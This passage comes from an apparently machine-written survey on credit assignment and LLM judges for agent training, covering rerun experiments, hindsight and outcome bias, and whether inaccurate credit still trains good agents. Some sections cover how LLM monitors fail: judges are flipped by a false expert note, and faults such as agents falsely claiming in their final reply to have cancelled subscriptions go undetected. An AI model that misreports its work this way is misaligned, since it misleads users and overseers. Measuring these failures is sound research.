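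The reference measurements were themselves noisy. Zhang measured 172 steps twice, with 16 reruns per action each time, for a total of 27,520 reruns. The two sets of measurements agreed fairly well on the size of the effects (an ordinary correlation of 0.736), but much less on their order across all the steps (a rank correlation of 0.330). Only three of the 172 effects were clearly different from zero, and when most effects are tiny, chance largely determines their order. Even perfect credit would therefore have a correlation well below 1 with these measurements, and both scores may match the true effects better than the first two rows suggest.

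Zhang also tested the scores as a way to choose where to intervene in 30 failed runs. The procedure picked the step with the lowest score, used one set of reruns to choose the best alternative action there, and tested that action in a second set. With the hindsight score, this raised success by 8.5 percentage points over repeating the original action. But the advantage over applying the same procedure at a randomly chosen step was only 3.3 points (interval −2.1 to 13.3). With the judge's scores, that advantage was 3.5 points (interval 0 to 9.0). Most of the benefit may have come from trying better actions rather than from choosing the right step.

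He et al. had even less success rerunning coding agents. In 499 attempts by the agents to find the files relevant to a software issue, the effects of single steps were too weak to locate with a practical number of reruns.

An easier objective check uses facts about the environment. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) labelled actions in 462 ALFWorld runs as milestones if they completed a subgoal, such as heating a mug, and as no-ops if they changed nothing. Their main judge was JEV, a model that takes a question and outputs a score instead of text. When they asked JEV whether each action had helped, milestones scored 0.36 higher than no-ops in the same run. When they asked whether the task would succeed after the action, the difference was 0.05. The first question therefore separates productive actions from idle ones, but completing a subgoal isn't the same as changing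 the outcome, since an action such as reading a sign can decide a run without completing a subgoal.

Labels from reruns seem to overlap with human labels. AgenTracer, which Zhang and colleagues trained on rerun labels, beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 by up to 18% on the human labels in Who&When.

### Is there one step to find?

Low scores may be due to flawed labels as well as weak judges. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure often has several plausible decisive steps, and attributes much of the models' poor performance to benchmarks that accept only one. Human annotators also disagree about the step. In the first round of labelling for *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, their agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although they later settled the uncertain cases together.

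Benchmarks also define the decisive error differently, so a judge's answer can be correct on one and wrong on another. Suppose one agent invents a fact and, two steps later, a second agent assigned to check facts misses it. Who&When counts the invention as the decisive error if correcting it would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the run was still recoverable until the checker missed the error.

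Some failures have no decisive step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examined 596 failed runs in simulated airline and retail tasks. After each step, a program checked whether the correct remaining actions could still produce the required result. In 66 runs, a step made that result impossible. The result remained possible throughout the other 530, so the agent failed by leaving something undone.

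This finding also makes some of the high scores less informative, because a judge could score well on conventional labels without analyzing the failure. Those labels mark the point where the agent gave up, and a rule that used only a step's position matched them up to 96% of the time. On the 66 runs with a verified decisive step, the best such rule was right 44% of the time, compared with 43% for random choices. Accepting several answers also makes scores less informative, because random guesses then succeed more often.

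A stronger defence is that training requires less than a correct ranking of steps. Adding the same amount to the credit for every action at one step, as with the extra 0.4 in RUDDER's first reward, changes that step's rank but not the average update. Near misses can also be useful. A developer sent to the step next to the mistake will probably find it, and training with FAULT produced a better agent even though its heaviest penalty missed the exact step the judge identified in 73% of the runs checked.

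### An experiment that would settle the question

Assigned credit is easiest to check when researchers create the failure themselves. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by exactly replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting an error. But an inserted error may be easier to spot than a natural one. *LongRCA Bench* contains 1,140 long runs that failed naturally, each labelled with its root cause.

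A decisive test would measure the effects of steps in natural runs, both successful and failed. It would choose steps at random and restore the complete state before each one. Restoring the state is easy to get wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, made copies of 24 saved states in an environment where tools failed at random 20% of the time. The copies always agreed with each other, but in 20 of the 24 cases they behaved differently from the original run because the saved state omitted the position in the random number sequence. Saving that position removed every difference. The test should therefore first repeat each run unchanged and compare it with the original.

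From each restored step, the agent would continue 200 times after its original action and 200 times after choosing an action again. The difference between the two success rates estimates the advantage, with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. For 172 steps, this would take 68,800 reruns, two and a half times as many as Haiyue Zhang ran. Comparing estimates from each half of the reruns would show how consistent the measurements are, which limits how well any score could agree with them.

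Researchers would then score the same steps with every disputed kind of credit, including GiGPO, attention weights, FAULT's penalties and human labels. They would use random choices and a rule based only on position as baselines, and report failures with no decisive step separately. The most useful result for training would be how often each method gets the sign right on steps with a clear effect. If a judge did no better than the position rule, its apparent skill would come from positional patterns in the labels. If it came close to the level of agreement between the two halves, reading the log could replace most of the reruns.

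## Does knowing the outcome help or mislead the judge?

A complete log of a finished run usually shows how the run ended. Knowing the outcome can help a judge see what an early step was for, but it can also tempt the judge to fault a sound step because the run failed, or to approve a careless one because it succeeded.

### How outcomes sway people

Psychologists distinguish two errors. Hindsight bias is seeing an outcome as more predictable than it was, which Baruch Fischhoff described in 1975 in "Hindsight is not equal to foresight". Outcome bias is judging a decision by its result instead of by what the decider knew at the time, which Jonathan Baron and John Hershey examined in a 1988 paper. In the failed key-and-door run, the agent had an 80% chance of success once it held the key. After seeing the wrong door open, a judge with hindsight bias would put that chance lower, and one with outcome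 bias would call the pickup a poor decision.

Hindsight bias arises partly because people search for an explanation of the outcome, according to research quoted in Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*. They concentrate on earlier events that fit the outcome and give little weight to those that don't. A judge that has to name the steps behind a failure is doing the same kind of search.

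If two friends drive home equally drunk and only one hits a pedestrian, people often judge that driver more harshly, partly because the accident now seems more likely. *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) describes two experiments on this effect by Kneer and Skoczeń. In the first, participants estimated the risk before learning whether any harm had occurred. Those who would later learn of a bad outcome gave similar estimates to those who wouldn't. After learning of it, they rated the outcome as more probable, saw more negligence, and assigned more blame and punishment than the other group. These differences ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations, so estimating the risk first didn't prevent the shift.

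When each participant saw both endings in the second experiment, the differences in perceived risk and negligence shrank to at most 0.26 standard deviations. Differences in blame and punishment remained larger.

### When an outcome is fair evidence

A bad outcome can be a good reason to rate a decision lower if the judge knows less than the decider did, because the outcome can provide some of the missing information. Suppose half of all agents read a sign and open the right door 90% of the time, while the other half guess and are right 50% of the time. If the log doesn't show whether the agent read the sign, a failure raises the probability that it guessed from 50% to 83%, so the judge should rate the decision lower. The judge learns nothing more about the agent's care from the failure if the log shows that it read the sign.

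An outcome can also reveal how the world works. If the right door never changes, one failure shows that the chosen door was wrong, and a good judge would change its view completely. But if a tool has succeeded in 202 of 240 runs, one more failure lowers its success rate only from 84.2% to 83.8%, so a good judge would hardly change its view.

### The same biases in language models

Almeida and colleagues repeated both legal experiments with four language models. In the first, GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 shifted on all six questions, by 1.4 to 6.0 standard deviations. Gemini Pro shifted only on the two questions about probability, but it gave few valid answers. These figures make the contrast with people look larger than it is, because the models' answers varied less, so the same shift in ratings amounts to more standard deviations.

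Showing both endings helped some models. GPT-4's ratings of probability, recklessness and negligence no longer differed significantly between the endings, although it still assigned more blame and punishment after the bad one. The ending still strongly affected Claude 2.1's answers to most questions, and most of the differences between endings in Llama 2's answers grew.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including hindsight bias, and found each bias in at least some of them. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) used 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes, and asked models to estimate the probability of an outcome before and after learning that it had happened. When the prompt told them to set the outcome aside, GPT-6.1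 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave lower estimates on average than they had before learning it, the opposite of hindsight bias.

Sonnet's estimates were 3.9 percentage points higher without that instruction, and Gemini's were 0.9 points higher at one of its two settings. Both differences are smaller than the 5 points Jhang had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. Both prompts also revealed the outcome, so comparing them doesn't show that the estimates were higher than those made before the outcome was known.

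In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested judges that could inspect files, query databases and run code before deciding whether an agent had succeeded. They added a false note that an expert had reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. The note reversed up to 40% of the verdicts that the judge got right without it. In 67–75% of these reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge gathered the evidence, reached the correct conclusion, and then deferred to the note. On four of the five datasets, judges were more easily swayed to reject good work than to accept bad work.

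Like such a note, a final score in a judge's prompt is definite and appears to come from an authority. If the scoring program makes a mistake, the judge may invent an explanation for a failure that never happened. But the experiment used false notes, so it doesn't test whether a correct score does harm.

### The case for hindsight

*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, by Liu and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence that seeing the rest of a run helps the judge. They tested JEV and two other decision models, which can both choose and score actions, along with three versions of ordinary language models that answered the same questions.

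The researchers began with 116 moments in ALFWorld where the agent stood at the destination with an object it still had to clean, heat or cool. When choosing the next action, JEV assigned a 63.8% probability to putting the object down and only 14.6% to actions that led towards the required treatment. All six models leaned towards the easier action.

The same models then judged the first action after such a moment in runs that went on to succeed. JEV's average score for these actions was 0.41 when it was given the run only up to that action, and 0.59 when it was given the whole run. The other five models' scores also rose. The increase alone could be outcome bias, since a judge that rated every step of a successful run more highly would produce the same result.

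One of the paper's examples suggests the judges were doing more than that. An agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet, but it first put the cold mug there, then took it out and heated it. The table shows JEV's scores for three of its actions.

| Action | Run up to the action | Whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Puts the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Opens the microwave | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Looks around a second time | 0.25 | 0.23 |

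The scores moved in different directions, which a general preference for successful runs wouldn't explain. Opening the microwave gained credit because the later steps showed what it was for.

Liu and colleagues removed the success label from the log the judges saw and, in WebShop, also replaced the final page, which displays the score. The benefit therefore came from seeing what each action led to, though in ALFWorld a judge can often infer the result from the last observation.

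JEV separated useful actions from idle ones much better when asked whether each action had helped than when asked whether the task would succeed. With the whole run in view, the question about success has nearly the same answer at every step. But the question about helpfulness also included a warning that later failure doesn't erase earlier progress and that later success doesn't make a detour useful, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the question from the effect of the warning.

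Liu and colleagues then used JEV's scores for training. If s is the score of a step and s̄ is the average score in the group of runs, the step's advantage is

$$A_{i,t} = A^{\text{GRPO}}_{i,t} + 0.5\,(s_{i,t} - \bar s)$$

The table shows the success rates of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| What JEV saw | What JEV was asked | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No JEV scores (plain GRPO) | | 72.8% | 56.8% |
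| Run up to the action | Will the task succeed? | 79.0% | 67.7% |
| Run up to the action | Did the action help? | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| Whole run | Will the task succeed? | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| Whole run | Did the action help? | 82.9% | 71.4% |

In ALFWorld, showing the judge the whole run raised success by 4.6 points with one question and lowered it by 9.7 points with the other. Hindsight helped most in tasks where the agent had to clean, heat or cool an object first. The agent trained with the best combination solved 86.8% of these tasks, while JEV solved 14.7% when it chose the actions itself. A model can apparently recognize a necessary step afterwards even if it wouldn't have taken that step.

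The results are averages over three evaluations of each trained agent, not over repeated training runs, so the 4.6-point gain may partly reflect chance. The GRPO figures come from an earlier paper. GiGPO, which uses no judge, reached 86.7% in ALFWorld with a model of the same size, so hindsight scores weren't the best available source of credit there. The tasks also involve little luck. Heating a mug always works, for example, so later steps are reliable evidence of what earlier ones achieved.

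### The case against: lessons from bad luck

In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) studied the opposite situation, where chance decides the outcome and a single result means very little. Nakayashiki registered the design, fixing the materials and analysis before the main experiment began.

Nakayashiki created 256 small scenarios, each with a recurring task, such as exporting data, and two tools that could do it. A log of at least 180 past runs per tool gave the better one a success rate of 80–93% and the worse one 50–70%. The gap was wide enough that one more success or failure could not change which tool was better. The experiment then had three stages:

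1. A scripted agent used one of the tools, and the researcher assigned the outcome, either success or a temporary error.
2. A language model read this run and wrote a lesson, following the instructions of ReasoningBank, the memory method described earlier.
3. In a new session, the same model saw the full log, the result of the previous run and one note from memory. It then named the tool it would use first in the next run.

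The note was either the lesson or one of several controls, including an irrelevant fact about the task. The model could see the failure in every version, so comparing the versions separates the effect of the lesson from the effect of the failure itself.

After a chance failure of the better tool, the 11 models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases when they had the lesson written from that failure, compared with 0.4% when they had either the irrelevant fact or a lesson written from a success. The failure lesson did not have this effect by itself, because models that read it after a reported success chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time.

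Some of these choices were defensible. In half of the scenarios, the log didn't show whether failures were independent, so a recent error could have meant that the tool was still broken. In those scenarios, the lesson raised the rate of worse choices by about 18 percentage points, after allowing for the controls. In the other half, the log included a statement that failures were independent, one-off events. The increase there was only 4 points, but those choices were clear errors.

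Lessons from lucky successes did almost no harm. After the worse tool happened to succeed, models chose it again in 0.4% of cases with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant fact. ReasoningBank's instructions may explain the difference, because those for failed runs are written as if the agent did something wrong. AgentEvolver's rules for failed runs are written in a similar way. Nakayashiki didn't test this explanation, and the scripts also differed in that the agent gave a reason for choosing the better tool but not the worse one.

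Nakayashiki tried two remedies. The first added three sentences to the instructions, telling the model to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand and not to treat one outcome as proof that it was right or wrong. The second used the same neutral instructions after success and failure, and allowed the model to conclude that nothing needed to change. The table shows how often each of the six models with a clear effect chose the worse tool after the better one failed by chance.

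| Model | Ordinary lesson | Added sentences | Neutral instructions | Irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| All 11 models | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

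After the better tool had been used, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse one, whether they read the ordinary lesson or the irrelevant fact. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna showed small effects. One of Opus's lessons described the failure as "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)".

Even so, the harm didn't always come from a lesson that recommended the worse tool. Two-thirds of Opus's lessons from these failures mentioned that tool by name, and none of Grok's did. In the three harmful examples the paper prints, the lesson advised switching tools after an error during a run. In the next run, the model applied this advice to its first choice of tool, when no error had occurred.

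The study doesn't show how much of the effect came from the advice and how much from reading about the failure a second time. A comparison with a note that only repeated the failure would have separated the two. Every failure in the study was also temporary. An instruction to disregard such failures might also make a model slow to notice when a tool has really broken.

### What raw detection rates hide

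Outcome bias can also lead a judge to overlook a bad step when the result is good. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists this error as "fallacy oversight" among the known biases of language-model judges. Its example is the argument that 3.8 is larger than 3.11 because it has fewer digits, which reaches a true conclusion through wrong reasoning.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) presents a test for such cases. A scripted agent handles requests correctly at a simulated customer support desk. A program then inserts one fault into a correct run, such as issuing a refund without checking that the customer is eligible. Four of the six types of fault leave the agent's final reply unchanged.

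A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model judged these runs from only the customer's request and the final reply. This input was the same with and without these four types of fault, so the model can't have detected them. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of them, but this doesn't show skill, because it flagged the correct versions of the same runs just as often.

Mohammadi's solution is to pair every faulty run with the correct run it came from and subtract the two rates:

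$$\Delta = P(\text{flag} \mid \text{faulty run}) - P(\text{flag} \mid \text{its correct version})$$

For the judge that saw only the reply, Δ was zero on all four types of fault. The same model reached a Δ of 1 when it saw every step and was told to check each one. It flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the same instructions detected 99% of all faults, but it also flagged every correct run, so it failed to distinguish faulty runs from correct ones.

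The step-checking judge did poorly when the inserted fault was a false promise in the final reply, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that didn't exist. Δ was only 0.18 for these faults, and eight of the nine promises it caught were the same sentence, which offered a voucher. The judge usually discussed the reply without comparing it with the record.

Inserted faults may also differ from real ones. When a Qwen model acted as the agent in 60 runs, a rule-based checker found faults in 13, all of which had stopped too early. The judge that saw only the reply flagged 11 of these 13 runs and 18 of the other 47, while the step-checking judge flagged 6 of the 13 and 4 of the 47. The reply-only judge separated the two groups slightly better, with a 46-point difference in flag rates compared with 38 for the step-checking judge, but the sample is small and the checker can't detect every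 type of fault.

The pairing method could also measure outcome bias. Researchers could save a run just after the agent picks up the key, continue it to one successful and one failed ending, and have the judge rate the pickup in both. If the endings differ only because of later luck, the average difference between the two ratings would measure how much the ending influenced the judge.

### Comparing the remedies

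Hiding the final score from the judge is easy, and DRACO does it. This keeps the judge from deferring to the score, but the last few steps often reveal the outcome anyway. Hiding the score can also discard useful evidence. For example, a repair may fail a hidden test even though the log looks flawless, and a judge without the result would have no reason to look more closely.

An easier approach is to show the judge the outcome and tell it to ignore it. This worked for Jhang's probability estimates but only partly for Nakayashiki's lessons. Unlike withholding the outcome, the instruction depends on the model's ability to disregard what it has read, a distinction Jhang credits to *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026).

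Asking about each step has stronger support. Mohammadi varied what the judge saw separately from what it had to assess. For the four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, a judge that saw every step reached a Δ of 1 when told to check each step, but 0.69 when told to assess only the reply. When the judge was told to check each step but saw only the reply, Δ fell back to zero. The judge therefore needs both the full evidence and instructions to check each step.

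The judge could also rate each step before it sees what followed. If it may revise the rating later, the bias can return, as it did for both people and models in the legal experiment. If the first rating is final, the outcome can't influence it, but the judge also can't learn from later steps. JEV's score for opening the microwave, for example, would have stayed at 0.20. The agents that Liu and colleagues trained on such ratings still beat plain GRPO by 5 to 11 points, so the loss is tolerable. Final ratings may even be better when luck decides many outcomes, but no one has compared the two in such a task.

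Comparing runs with different endings can reduce the bias as well as measure it. Seeing both endings reduced it in people and GPT-4, but not in Llama 2. Self-Credit uses a related idea by cancelling the extra credit for a step that agents cite in both successful and failed runs.

For tasks with little randomness, the best-supported design is to show the judge the whole run without the score and ask whether each step helped. In tasks where sound decisions often fail by chance, the judge also needs to know how often such decisions normally succeed.

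### Why luck averages out and a consistent bias does not

Luck affects ordinary policy-gradient training too, since a sound action gets blame whenever the run fails. But the next run brings new luck. Suppose the credit for action a in state s is

$$C = A(s,a) + b(s,a) + \varepsilon$$

where A is the true advantage, b is the judge's consistent error and ε is luck, which averages zero for each action. Over N runs, the scatter due to luck shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The error b stays the same however many runs the agent makes, because the same model reads all of them with the same instructions.

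Some consistent errors are harmless. Imagine a judge that subtracts a fixed amount β from every step of every failed run. With scores of 0 and 1, an action leads to failure with probability 1 − Q(s, a), so its average credit becomes

$$A(s,a) - \beta\,[1 - Q(s,a)] = (1+\beta)\,A(s,a) - \beta\,[1 - V(s)]$$

The last term is the same for every action in the state, so it cancels in the average update and leaves the true advantage, slightly enlarged. Crude outcome bias of this kind therefore acts like a larger reward for success.

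The judge's error does damage when it affects some actions more than others. Suppose reading a sign raises an agent's chance of success from 80% to 85%, and the agent reads it half the time. The true advantage of reading is +0.025, and that of walking past is −0.025. Suppose also that after a failure, the judge always calls reading the sign a waste of time and subtracts 0.5 from its credit, but never penalizes walking past. Since 15% of the runs with reading fail, this lowers the average credit for reading by 0.075, to −0.05, so training favours walking past. After 10,000 runs with each choice, luck would move each average by only about 0.004, too little to hide or correct the judge's error.

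Written lessons don't average out luck the way a policy gradient does. If a tool works 84% of the time, a policy gradient averages over about five successes for each failure, but a memory that stores advice from the latest failure may contain none of those successes.

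## Does inaccurate credit still train better agents?

Agents often improve when trained on credit of doubtful accuracy, as FAULT's agents did. Some conclude that task success is the only test that counts, and that return equivalence keeps the best policy the same however a method divides the score among steps. Others reply that inaccurate credit teaches agents bad habits. Which side is right depends on the kind of error and on how the training algorithm uses the credit.

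### Rewards that depend on later actions

Policy-gradient methods usually credit an action only with the rewards that come after it. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the reason: an action can't affect rewards that came before it. Let h_t be the record of the run just before action a_t, and let r_k be the reward of an earlier step. If h_t already determines r_k, then

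$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_k\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[r_k\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\mid h_t\big]\Big]=0$$

The inner average is zero because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1, so raising one lowers the others. Leaving out earlier rewards therefore removes noise without changing the average update.

Prediction differences meet this condition, because RUDDER's reward for a step uses only what has happened so far. If the correction comes at the end of the run, the rewards from step t onwards add up to R − ĝ_{t−1}, the score minus the prediction made just before the step. The prediction acts as a baseline, and a bad one makes the update noisier but not wrong on average. (Spreading the correction evenly over the run weakens this, because early steps then receive part of an error that depends on later actions.)

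A judge, an attention layer or a Shapley calculation that uses the whole run can give an early step a reward that depends on a later action. The update for that later action leaves out the early reward, so it misses part of the action's effect. The omitted rewards act as a baseline that depends on the action, and *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines* (2017) shows that such a baseline can bias the update because it no longer factors out of the sum over actions.

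The table shows the result for an agent that has picked up the key, taken the detour and reached the doors. The last column is the difference between the two doors in the reward used for training. The true difference is 1.

| Where the reward goes | Key, detour and right door | Wrong door | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at the end | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| RUDDER, exact predictions | 0.8, 0, 0.2 | −0.8 | 1 |
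| RUDDER, faulty predictor | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | −0.9 | 1 |
| Shapley shares | 0.45, 0, 0.15 | −0.6 | 0.75 |
| Equal attention to key and door | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| All on the detour after a success | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Too much on the key after a success | 1.2, 0, −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

The faulty predictor ignores the key and overrates the detour. Its credit is badly wrong, but it still trains the agent to choose the right door. If the whole reward for a success is placed on the detour, the agent learns to take the key but keeps choosing the right door only 80% of the time. In the last row, training favours the wrong door, although the rewards in every run still add up to that run's score.

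Counting the full return at every step removes the bias, but it also removes the benefit of redistribution. The redistributed rewards add up to R, so every step receives R, just as it would without redistribution.

Information from later in the run causes no bias if the omitted rewards have the same average whichever action the agent takes. Harutyunyan and colleagues proved that their hindsight term meets this requirement even though it is correlated with the action. *Hindsight Value Function for Variance Reduction in Stochastic Dynamic Environment* (2021) is more cautious and uses only future information that is independent of the agent's actions.

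Return equivalence therefore guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but not that a training algorithm moves towards it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues write that "even non-optimal reward redistributions ensure correct learning". This doesn't hold for one of their policy-gradient variants, which credits an action with its immediate redistributed reward alone. With the faulty predictor, taking the key would bring no advantage under that variant, while the detour would bring a gain of 0.5. Discounting later rewards causes a milder version of the same problem, because the undeserved reward arrives before the rewards that offset it.

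### Weights that multiply the advantage

Many methods from 2026, including Self-Credit, DRACO and RREDCoT, multiply the run's advantage by a weight for each step instead of redistributing rewards. RUDDER's first theorem doesn't cover these weights, even when they add up to 1, as Ielanskyi and colleagues require.

Suppose the weight w depends only on the state and action, and b is the average score of the group. The average credit of an action is then

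$$\mathbb{E}[\text{credit}\mid s,a]=w(s,a)\,\big[Q(s,a)-b\big]$$

In the key-and-door task, b is 0.4. An agent that holds the key succeeds 80% of the time whether or not it takes the detour, so under GRPO both choices have an average credit of 0.4 and training favours neither. If the detour has a weight of 2 and skipping it has a weight of 1, their credits become 0.8 and 0.4, and training favours the useless detour. Training would still favour the detour if it lowered the chance of success to 70%, because its credit would be 2 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.6, which is more than 0.4. No condition on the sum of the weights prevents this.

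The bias shrinks as b approaches the value of the state, for example once the agent almost always takes the key. Subtracting the state's value before multiplying would be safer, because a positive weight can't change the sign of a true advantage. The weight also must not depend on how the run ended, so Self-Credit's comparison between successful and failed runs matters.

### What happens when the credit is false

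Some experiments replace a method's credit with random or uniform credit to test whether it matters where the credit goes. The earlier results mostly suggest that it does. Random and equal shares did not help SPA in ALFWorld, SCAR beat an equal split on three tasks, and Self-Credit did about eight points worse with random citations. But an equal split produced most of ABC's gain in dialogue, so spreading out a reward can help by itself.

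*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this question with a shuffled control. Its method, GACA, mixes GRPO's credit for the whole run with GiGPO's credit for each step. It gives step credit more weight when the agent's output was improbable for its length, compared with the rest of the run. The control shuffles these improbability scores among the steps of each run, so the scores are the same but no longer match their steps. The table gives ALFWorld success for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

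| Weight on step credit | Success |
|---|---|
| 0 at every step | 85.94% |
| 1 at every step | 84.60% |
| 0.5 at every step | 93.05% |
| 0.75 at every step | 92.41% |
| Higher for improbable outputs | 96.88% |
| The same scores, shuffled | 88.54% |

GACA's average weight was about 0.75, so shuffling the weights did worse than giving every step the average. Misplaced weights can therefore be worse than uniform ones. However, the control shuffled how much the method relied on each kind of credit, not the credit itself. An improbable output also isn't necessarily important. The 96.88% comes from one training run, evaluated three times at the checkpoint with the highest validation success.

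A shuffled-credit test in *CausalEvo* (2026), which improves the written skills of health agents, supports the same conclusion but is too small for us to be sure. The agent answered 17 of 24 test cases correctly with the real credit and 15 with shuffled credit.

Other ablations separate the effect of credit from that of the rest of the method. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026), runs branch from shared beginnings, and the full method reached 93.8% in ALFWorld, compared with 72.9% for GRPO. Without the hindsight credit for branches, it reached 89.8%, so about four-fifths of the gain came from other parts of the method. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) credits steps in failed runs when they match a reference. Matching them in chronological order instead of letting all steps compete lowered performance by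 3.3 points over three seeds, but it also reduced the number of credited steps.

Detailed credit can also do harm. According to *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, naively designed rewards for each turn lowered performance by up to 14 percentage points. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) tested a simple rule that gave 0 to invalid steps, repeated steps and steps that had no effect, and 1 to all others. In ALFWorld, the rule helped at the tenth training iteration but later did worse than plain GRPO, though the paper ran each version only once.

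The same paper shows how sensible scores can train bad behavior. An untrained WebShop agent usually buys the wrong product, so its purchases score low and its searches score high. With a single baseline for all steps, the agent learned to browse more and buy less. Comparing purchases only with other purchases, and searches only with other searches, addresses this.

### Evidence-calibrated credit

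Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough*, examined a weakness of GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same state. In one example, seven of eight runs take action A and six of those succeed, while one run takes action B and succeeds. Without discounting, B receives a credit of +0.38 and the seven runs with A average −0.05, although a single success is weak evidence about B. As the agent settled on preferred actions during training, the share of states where some actions have several samples and others may have only one rose from 9% to 28%.

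This is mostly noise, although the paper calls it a bias. If B had failed, GiGPO would have given it −1.73, so an action that succeeds half the time still gets clearly negative credit on average. But noise can destabilize training when each comparison uses at most eight runs of a task.

The proposed method, ECPO, makes three changes. It pools all runs that took the same action from a state, so they share one estimate. It then moves each estimate towards the average for the state, most strongly for rare actions:

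$$\tilde\mu_a=\frac{n_a\bar G_a+\kappa\mu}{n_a+\kappa}$$

Here n_a is the number of runs with action a, Ḡ_a is their average return, μ is the average for the state, and κ is 2. ECPO then multiplies the rescaled estimates by a gate that is close to zero when returns vary much more within each action than between actions.

In the example, the rescaling largely undoes the second change. B's estimate falls from 1.00 to 0.92, but dividing by the now smaller spread between the actions raises its advantage to +1.34, well above GiGPO's +0.38. The gate then reduces it to about +0.03. The gate therefore provides nearly all the protection against a lucky single run. (The experiments also applied further thresholds to the gate, which this calculation leaves out.)

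The table shows ALFWorld success for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaged over three seeds.

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| GiGPO | 87.5% |
| With pooled and adjusted estimates | 89.8% |
| With the gate | 89.6% |
| With both (ECPO) | 92.7% |

Pooling may explain most of the result in the second row. Removing it from *BLPO* (2026), which also pools returns by action, lowered performance by 8.4 points on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks and 7.8 points in WebShop. ECPO raised WebShop success from 64.6% to 71.9%, but gained only 1.1 and 2.3 points with a 7-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's success on ALFWorld tasks that require moving two objects fell from 91.7% to 81.7%.

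Extra computation can't easily explain ECPO's main result. The method increased the computation needed to calculate advantages by 0.1%, and with eight runs per task it outperformed GiGPO, which reached 90.6% with ten. This is good evidence that more reliable credit helps, although Li and colleagues didn't compare the credit given to a step with the measured effect of changing it.

### What the published comparisons control

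Many credit methods add something to training besides better credit. RREDCoT uses a reference solution and more computing power than GRPO, and FAULT's agent first learns to write diagnoses. Randomized return decomposition penalizes uneven rewards, which is a form of regularization that limits how much a network can fit to noise.

In an audit of 42 papers on credit assignment for language models, Zhang recorded what each one reported:

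| Reported in the paper | Papers |
|---|---|
| A comparison with credit for the whole run | 40 |
| An ablation of the credit method | 39 |
| The same model, data and budget for both sides | 19 |
| A figure for the extra cost of the credit | 21 |
| Repeated training runs | 10 |
| Repeated evaluation of a trained model only | 7 |
| No measure of uncertainty | 21 |

Most of the 42 papers test whether their credit component matters, but fewer than half fully match the budgets, and fewer than a quarter repeat the training. The papers aren't a random sample, and a missing measurement doesn't mean a method fails.

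Zhang also found no systematic answer to whether a fixed amount of computation is better used for more runs with crude credit or fewer runs with precise credit. Zhang conjectures that precise credit becomes worthwhile as runs get longer. Counterfactual Rollout Replay supports this conjecture for software repair, where it beat GRPO by five points with equal GPU time.

### When uniform credit turns against tool calls

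Uniform credit has its own systematic effects. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (November 2026) studied models that solve maths problems by writing and running code. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with a multi-turn version of GRPO improved at first, but later performed worse than a model trained without tools. It still called its tools about as often, but more of the calls failed to run.

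This version of GRPO copies a run's score to each of its turns before computing the mean and standard deviation. If m̄⁺ and m̄⁻ are the average numbers of tool-call tokens per turn in correct and incorrect runs, the total credit on tool calls is

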